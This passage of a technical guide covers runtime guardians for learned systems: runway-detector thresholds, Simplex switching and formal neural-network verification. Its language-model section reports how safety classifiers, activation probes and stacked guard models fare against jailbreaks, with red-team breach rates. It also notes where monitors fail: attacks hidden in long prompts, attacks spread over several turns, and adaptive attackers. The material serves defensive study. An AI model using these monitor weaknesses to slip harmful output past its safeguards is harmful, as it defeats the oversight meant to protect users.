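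| Brain scans, uncertainty rule | 1.8% | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Driving, any missed object, readable rules | 3.2% | 0.0175 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Driving, missed stopped car, readable rules | 3.2% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.0002 |

The safety gains in different rows are hard to compare directly, because a guardian can't catch more errors than the primary model makes. Comparing each guardian with random rejection is more informative. The guardian for brain scans is about 20 times as good as random rejection, and the combined guardians for the runway are about 1.2 times as good.

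### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, engineers need a probe set that the guardian has not trained on either. They calculate the four measures at each possible threshold, rule out those with a higher availability cost than the fallback can handle, and choose the one with the lowest residual hazard. They then measure the chosen threshold again on new inputs, as they do when choosing ensemble members. For the runway detector, these inputs should show new runways. Dario and colleagues took the same precaution by keeping all images of each runway together when they divided their training data.

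The threshold also depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a false alarm. If it is H times as bad, the guardian should reject any output whose chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(H + 1), which is 4.8 percent when H is 20. Of the outputs that all three runway guardians accepted, 17.7 percent were wrong, so if H is above about 4.6, the aircraft would on average do better to ignore the detector and always use the fallback. H may be low for a single bad box, though.

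When several guardians run in a row, their false alarms add up, as they did for the runway detector, so engineers should set the thresholds together.

If a single alarm were enough to break off an approach, false alarms on 31 percent of images would end almost every approach at 30 images a second. Engineers can instead require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response. In the driving case of Salvi and colleagues, the car loses track of an object after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash. At ten images a second, these 14 misses take 1.4 seconds, and waiting for five alarms in a row would take 0.5 seconds, more than a third of that time.

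### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

When the primary model steers or brakes, the fallback is usually another controller. A common design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. When safety is at risk, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that the engineers trust.

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards a stop line at 10 metres per second, the trusted controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and half a second can pass before the brakes take effect. At constant speed, the aircraft covers 5 metres in that half second and needs another 25 metres to stop, so the switch must act at least 30 metres before the line. But if the advanced controller accelerates at 1 metre per second squared during the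 half second, the aircraft reaches 10.5 metres per second and needs 32.7 metres in total, so switching at 30 metres would be too late.

In general, the switch should transfer control if any command the advanced controller could give before the next check might take the system to a state from which the trusted controller can't recover. Engineers can try to prove in advance that the switch and the trusted controller meet this condition. A larger margin protects better against errors in measured speed or distance, but it also makes the switch take control away from the advanced controller more often.

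The original design assumes a backup already proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. The design prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural controller and retrains it during operation to make it safer.

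*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this basic design for protection during operation, combining a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switching mechanism.

In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and his colleagues applied Simplex to an aircraft that taxis by camera. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, they used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and gave the learned component a simulated defect to see whether the guardians would intervene. Collins Aerospace's slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), show a network trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. Several different monitors watched the system, which slowed or stopped the aircraft when the predicted sideways distance from the centreline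 became too large. One stated aim was to avoid unnecessary stops.

The demonstrations showed that such a system can intervene in time. Cofer and his colleagues did not publish how many errors it caught or missed, or how often it stopped the aircraft unnecessarily, so none of the four measures can be calculated.

### Guardians that share a sensor with the primary model

A Simplex switch can correct a bad command, but it may not act if it gets its position data from the same faulty camera as the controller. Perception guardians that use quantile limits or box abstraction have a similar weakness, because they use the same image as the runway detector. If the camera slips two degrees in its mount, the image is still sharp and well lit and shows an ordinary runway. Both guardians would probably accept it, even though the calculated position would be wrong.

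Box abstraction also depends on the detector's internal values, so whatever disturbs the detector can disturb the guardian. It missed 80 percent of the detector's errors on undamaged images and 94 percent under the heaviest noise, when the detector was wrong most often.

The rule check uses other sensors, so it is independent of the camera but cannot detect a bad image. None of the 15 kinds of damage could have triggered it. It also depends on satellite navigation. If the camera is on board as a backup for satellite navigation, the rule check would stop working when the aircraft most needs the camera.

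A better arrangement is to compare the camera's position estimate with one from a different source, such as the instrument landing system, and reject the camera's output if the two disagree. Ferreira and colleagues caution that a backup sensor helps when a signal is damaged but not when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar form, like the overturned truck.

Engineers can look for shared weaknesses by creating sensor faults on purpose and counting how many of the resulting errors the guardian misses. They might cover part of the lens, tilt the camera or freeze the picture. Freezing the picture is a particularly useful test because a guardian that examines one image at a time will find nothing unusual in it.

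## Build a guardian for a language model

A large language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, but the training sometimes fails, especially against a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around it. When the primary model is a language model, the guardian must catch harmful answers, and it raises a false alarm if it rejects a harmless request. No simple rule can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, so the guardian is usually another learned model, which makes errors of its own.

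### From a written policy to training data

The engineers start with a policy, in ordinary language, on what the primary model may and may not help with. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this policy a constitution. The engineers then use a language model to write many example requests and answers for each part of the policy, and train a classifier on them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes this procedure for a classifier that anyone can download. The classifier's policy has 46 parts, 29 on harmful requests and 17 on harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for a scam email could be paired with a request for a leaflet that teaches bank customers to recognise one. Without such pairs,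 the classifier may learn to reject certain words. The examples cover 46 languages, with harmful and harmless requests in each, so that the classifier doesn't treat an unusual language as a sign of harm.

Language models write cleaner and more uniform prompts than real users do, so a classifier can perform better on synthetic tests than in actual use. The HaloGuard developers tried to reduce this problem by imitating the style of real prompts. In their own measurements on seven public tests, the smaller version of their classifier missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and rejected 4.3 percent of harmless ones.

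### Checking the prompt and the answer

An input classifier scores the prompt before the primary model answers. An output classifier scores the answer while the primary model is still generating it, because waiting for the complete answer would delay every user. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a system with both classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers. It reduced the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7 percent more computing power. Synthetic attacks may be easier to stop than those of a determined person, who can keep changing a prompt until it works.

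An answer can be hard to judge without the question. "Yes, two of those are enough" could be about eggs or painkillers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the answer is being written. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the guardian needed 50 percent more computation than the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

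### Probes inside the primary model

A *probe* is a much cheaper guardian because it uses numbers that the primary model has already computed. While the model processes each token, its layers produce thousands of internal values, called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds them up:

score = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations at that token, w the list of weights and b a constant. A standard function turns the score into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

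Training a probe is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. A low score on the harmless paragraph is then hardly penalised, even if the exchange later turns harmful, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm.

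They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from *red-teamers*, people who attack a system at its developer's request. They set each guardian's threshold so that it rejected 0.1 percent of the conversations in a public collection. The best probe let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

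The probe and the classifier together did substantially better than either alone. Both learned from the same kind of examples, but the classifier uses the text while the probe uses the primary model's activations. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes. Combining those two text classifiers helped only modestly, which fits language models' tendency to make the same errors.

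The final system combines the scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. For example, if the probe gives a clear alarm of 3 and the classifier a mild all-clear of −1, the result is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77 percent probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for their comparison on the same exchanges they used to test it, which biases the comparison towards the combination. The combination's advantage is probably real, though, since equal weights did almost as well.

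### Cascades

Most requests are harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes computing. In a *cascade*, a cheap screen examines everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive check. The average cost per exchange is

cost of the screen + share flagged × cost of the check.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the screen was a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the check and flagged about 10 percent of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to check everything, and the screen accounted for 77 percent of that. In their final system, the screen is the probe, which uses almost no compute and flags about 5.5 percent of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

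The cascade can tolerate many false alarms from the screen because the check can still clear them, but the check never receives a harmful exchange that the screen has missed. If the screen flags 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the check confirms 97 percent of those, the cascade catches about 95 percent of all harmful exchanges. Engineers therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to flag almost every known attack.

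Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four systems, including their rebuilt 2025 system. They counted a breach as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing |
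|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Good evidence supports a large reduction in computing. If the rebuilt system added about 23.7 percent to the primary model's computing, as the original did, the final system would add less than 1 percent.

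Cunningham and colleagues' system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073 percent in their own rebuild of the 2025 system to 0.05 percent. They compare their result with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited, because the final system's breach rate is based on a single breach. If the final system were exactly as easy to breach as the rebuilt 2025 system, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15 percent of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a *universal jailbreak* of the final system, meaning one that works on all eight questions. One may still exist. The red-teamers found none for the cascade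 of two classifiers either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How many alarms are real

Even a guardian with very few errors can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardian catches 95 percent of harmful requests and rejects 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

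| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 alarms are real, or 8.7 percent. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent for half the alarms to be real. Raising the catch rate to 100 percent would bring the share of real alarms to only 9.1 percent.

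Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the fallback. If the guardian only refuses the request, users lose one legitimate request in 1,000, which many services could accept. If each alarm suspends an account or goes to a human reviewer, false alarms affect more than ten innocent users for every real case.

A further check on the alarms greatly increases the share that are real. If it confirms 98 percent of the real alarms and only 5 percent of the false ones, 931 real and about 500 false alarms remain, so 65 percent are real. The 5 percent figure may be too low, because a harmless request that looks dangerous to one classifier often looks dangerous to another.

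The residual hazard is 50 in 10 million, or five in a million, but that figure is low mainly because harmful requests are rare. The guardian still misses one harmful request in 20. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

### What distribution shift did to Google's probes

Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs on prompts that differed from the training data. Long prompts caused the greatest difficulty. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, long enough to hold several software projects.

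The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the result when the prompt is very long. A MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so a single misleading token can change its result. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to classify the prompts.

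| Guardian | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, automated red-teaming | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
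| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The simple probe failed almost completely on long prompts, which a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed. Training on long prompts solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. The selected design did about as well on long prompts without that expense.

It did not solve the other shifts. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42.5 percent of those from automated red-teaming. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

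False alarms would also be a problem if the probe worked alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent and one harmful request in 10,000, only about 1.3 percent of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade in which the probe accepts prompts with low scores, rejects those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Such a cascade can cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

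### Independent tests of open guard models

Several large companies publish guard models that developers without their own frontier model can download. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these prompts, 145 were new, and the rest came from public collections that the guards' developers may have used in training. The table shows the share of prompts that each of five guards classified correctly.

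| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All familiar prompts | All new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy fell by 57 percentage points on the new prompts. Young suspects that some guards had learned the public tests, but notes the gap could also come from a difference in style. The new prompts were written for the study, so they may favour the kinds of attack its author expected to work.

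The comparison also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the familiar prompts were harmless, while all but ten of the new ones were harmful, so a guard that accepts nearly everything scores worse on the new set. The published figures allow a rough correction. Among harmful prompts only, Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the familiar ones and about a third of the new ones, so it did get worse at detecting them. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught a little over 20 percent of the familiar ones and between 19 and 27 percent of the new ones, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

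Young recommends judging guards by how well they handle new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap in accuracy between familiar and new prompts. But it was right on only about half of each set, so the small gap is a poor reason to choose it. Even the best guards are not ready to be used alone. Qwen3Guard was wrong on 8.8 percent of the harmless prompts, most of which were ordinary conversations. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, that error rate would produce about a thousand false alarms for each harmful request caught.

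Two guards sometimes answered the request instead of giving a verdict, a failure that a traditional monitor cannot have. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 percent. Software around a guard model should therefore never show the guard's text to the user, and should treat anything other than a valid "safe" verdict as a rejection. With that rule, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B would have stopped 87.5 percent of the harmful prompts, but also 34 percent of the harmless ones.

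The wording of the instructions can also affect a guardian's accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent across seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

### Stacked guards

If one guard misses too much, one remedy is to add another and reject whatever either flags. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much this helps, using five attack methods on two older language models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The attacker had 100 harmful goals and between 5 and 80 attempts at each, depending on the method. A goal counted as reached if any attempt succeeded.

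Their main measure is the relative fall in the share of goals reached, (before − after) / before, averaged over the attacks and the two models, so an 80 percent reduction doesn't mean the guards blocked 80 percent of the prompts.

Llama Guard 3 alone reduced successes by 67.0 percent, and WildGuard alone by 70.8 percent. If their failures were independent, using both would leave 0.330 × 0.292 = 0.096 of the successes, a reduction of 90.4 percent. The measured reduction with both was 83.7 percent, which leaves 1.7 times as many successes as independent failures would. The table gives the same calculation for larger stacks. Its last row multiplies the measured results of the two pairs.

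| Guards | Measured reduction | Predicted from the averages if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the output | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| The same plus GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| The same plus GuardReasoner and XGuard | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard, on the input | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| The input pair, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | 97.1% |

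The third and fourth output guards added little. Combining input guards with output guards worked better, perhaps because they judge different text.

Multiplying averages is only a rough test of independence, because the attacks differ in difficulty. One attack still achieved 97 percent of its goals against Llama Guard and at least 60 percent against WildGuard, while others nearly always failed against both. Doing the calculation separately for each attack and model, then averaging the results, predicts a reduction of 83.6 percent for this pair, almost exactly the measured value. As in the Eckhardt and Lee model, inputs that are hard for both guardians can explain the whole shortfall.

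The close match is partly luck. With the three easier methods, attackers reached 2 to 11 percent of their goals against the pair, compared with a predicted 0.2 to 4 percent if the guards were independent. With the two harder methods, they reached 33 percent on average, below the predicted 38 percent. This is probably because these methods gave the attacker dozens of attempts at each goal. Each guard may miss a different attempt, but a single attempt has to get past both guards to succeed against the pair.

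False alarms add up with combined guards, as they did for the runway detector. Luo and Han tested the combination of input and output pairs on two newer models with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It rejected 7 to 8 percent of them, while the models without guards rejected none. A lighter stack of two input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, rejected 1.2 percent. That stack had reduced attacks on the older models by 86.7 percent.

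Another language model judges whether each attack succeeded, so the measured reductions depend on its verdicts. These matched Luo and Han's own verdicts for 90 percent of a sample of answers from guarded models. The judge's errors could easily account for a difference of about one percentage point, such as that between three output guards and four.

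## State a property and prove it for a neural network

A formal proof covers every input in a chosen set, not only the ones engineers have tested. To get one, engineers have to state a property precisely and find a program that can prove it for their network in a reasonable time.

### How to write a property

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for each of them. The program that tries to prove the property, called a *verifier*, looks for a *counterexample*, which is an input in the set whose output violates the condition. If the verifier finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. If it runs out of time or its method is too coarse, the result is "unknown".

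*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes VNN-LIB, the standard file format in which engineers describe a counterexample to the property they want to prove. To prove that an output y is at most 1.5 whenever the input x is between −1 and 1, they write "−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5". The verifier returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some x meets these conditions and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" means the property holds.

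The most common property for image classifiers is *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to one image leave its label unchanged. If the image has pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and its correct class is c, then

- inputs: all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i
- condition: class c has a higher score than every other class.

A counterexample is an image within these limits on which some other class scores at least as high as c. Each photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. With ε = 1/255, each value may move up or down by at most one brightness step, which allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images. The property Cohen and colleagues proved for landing images has the same form, with box overlap in place of the class label.

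A behavioural rule covers a whole range of situations, not just inputs close to one example. The best-known rules are for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

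Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and four colleagues published ten properties of these networks along with their verifier, *Reluplex* (2017). The third property is about an aircraft straight ahead that is flying towards one's own:

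- distance: 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- direction: within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading: at least 3.10 radians, almost exactly opposite
- own speed: at least 980 feet per second
- other aircraft's speed: at least 960 feet per second
- condition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. Proving the property therefore rules out a gross error, but it can't show that the system warned early enough.

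The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 cases. The property is false in 47 of them.

Engineers can write similar rules for other equipment. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the networks' properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Others require *monotonicity*, meaning that the estimate moves in only one direction as certain readings rise.

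### Interval propagation

The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to calculate by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. The task is to prove that y is at most 1.5 by a method that would also work on a network nobody understands.

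*Interval propagation* calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, one layer at a time:

1. x is between −1 and 1, so −x is too.
2. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are therefore each between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y is between 0 and 2.

The proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5. The failed proof does not provide a counterexample, because no x makes y equal to 2. The method gets 2 by adding the two maxima, but ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1.

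Interval propagation is *sound*, meaning it never proves a false property, but *incomplete*, because it can fail to prove a true one. It takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. But in a deep network, the intervals usually widen at each layer until they are useless.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. ReLU is not a straight line, but two straight lines can enclose it. If interval propagation has shown that a unit's input z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

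ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so

- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2
- y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and the bound of 1 proves the property. If a unit's input z can't change sign, ReLU needs no approximation because it is always z or always 0.

When a later layer multiplies a unit by a negative weight, the upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on the unit. Any line ReLU(z) ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice of α matters. Consider a slightly harder network,

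w = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x), again for x between −1 and 1,

and the property that w is at most 0.6. The property is true, since w is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.5. The upper line for ReLU(x + 0.5) is 0.75(x + 1), so w ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2αx. With α = 0 this gives a bound of 1.5, and with α = 1 it gives 2. The best slope, 0.375, gives 0.75, which is still too high.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works backward from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with a line. It automatically adjusts the slopes of these lines step by step to tighten the bound.

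### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten a loose bound by dividing the problem into smaller cases. Splitting the first network at x = 0 is enough to prove its property, even with plain intervals. ReLU(−x) is 0 for x between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x) is 0 for x between −1 and 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

The proof for the second network requires splitting the inputs at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0, and the upper bounding line for ReLU(x + 0.5) is now 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5. For x ≥ 0, both units are linear and w = 0.5 − x. In both cases w is at most 0.5, which proves that it is at most 0.6.

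*Branch and bound* repeats this:

1. Search for a counterexample by trying inputs that push the output towards a violation.
2. If none turns up, calculate a bound for the whole input set.
3. If the bound proves the property, stop.
4. Otherwise split the set into two cases and calculate a bound for each.
5. Drop every case whose bound proves the property, and split the others again until none is left, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

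The verifier can split a problem into cases by dividing the range of an input or by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU unit separately. Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. An image has thousands, so splitting on units is usually better. Graphics processors can calculate the bounds for many cases at once, which is a large part of why current verifiers are fast.

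### Exact encodings

Engineers can also translate the network and the property into a problem for a general-purpose solver. An *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. For the first network, it would look for values that satisfy

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b and y > 1.5.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows the outputs of ReLU units not to match their inputs and corrects them as it proceeds. It might begin with x = 0 and a = b = 0.8, which meets the linear constraints although both ReLUs should be 0. Changing x to 0.8 corrects a, but b should then be 0, which would reduce y to 0.8. If such repairs go on too long, the solver splits the problem into two cases for one of the units. If x ≥ 0, b must be 0 and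 y is at most 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. If x ≤ 0, a must be 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases are impossible, so the answer is "unsat".

*Mixed-integer programming* represents each ReLU by linear constraints and a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For h = ReLU(z), with z between l and u,

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with s = 0 they force h = 0. The solver then finds the largest possible y, which is 1. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible h would lie on the upper line of the linear relaxation. Solvers use this relaxed version to get quick bounds and then branch on the switches.

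Exact methods are *complete* in principle, meaning that with enough time they always find a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound on ReLU units is also complete. But the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns, so a verifier is practical only if its bounds rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

### Why no method is always fast

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given set of outputs is *NP-complete*, even for networks with one layer and simple specifications. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. The revised version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022),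 shows that the result still holds if all the units are ReLUs.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the clause "A or not B or C", and represent true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each clause, and a few more to detect inputs other than 0 and 1, all the units can output 0 at once if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether it has one is an NP-complete problem. The competition uses 100 networks built on this principle to test verifiers, because the right answers are known in advance.

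In the worst case, each ReLU whose sign is undecided doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more of them. Typical cases can be much easier. For example, four verifiers solved all 100 logic puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. But engineers can't reliably predict the running time from the size of the network, so they have to set a time limit and decide what to do if the verifier returns "unknown".

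How hard a function is to verify also depends on how the network computes it. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to contain more units whose inputs can change sign, which makes its properties harder to prove even though its outputs stay the same.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and outputs the most common answer. In the standard version, published by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019, the noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The method doesn't analyse the network's units, so it works for networks of any size, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

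If the most common class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, then the smoothed answer can't change for any alteration of the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,570 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. A statistical test gives 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.95. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, R is 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41. An attacker could change one pixel value by up to 0.41 without changing the answer, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.9 brightness steps each. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the same radius allows only about 0.27 steps per value. Even if all 10,000 copies had received the same label, R would have been only 0.80.

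There is a 0.1 percent chance that the sampling was unlucky and p is below 0.95. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so an engineer who deploys the original network instead has no guarantee. A larger σ can give a larger radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier images, which lowers accuracy.

Smoothing is also slow in use. Processing 10,000 copies of one image would take three to six minutes at the 30 to 60 images a second that Valentin and colleagues' runway networks reach on a laptop. Using fewer copies is faster but reduces the radius the system can certify.

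### Training for verifiability

A network trained in the ordinary way may be robust around an image and still be impossible to verify in the time available. *Certified training* makes verification easier by including the bounds in the training. For each training image, the software propagates intervals from the permitted pixel changes, calculates the worst scores these intervals allow, and adjusts the weights to improve those scores. This penalises loose intervals even when the network's real outputs are fine, as with the network whose output never exceeds 1 but for which interval propagation gave an upper bound of 2. Training therefore favours functions with tight intervals, which may not fit the data as well.

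The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for three pairs of convolutional networks, all trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method that combines this interval penalty with ordinary training on adversarial images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
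|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
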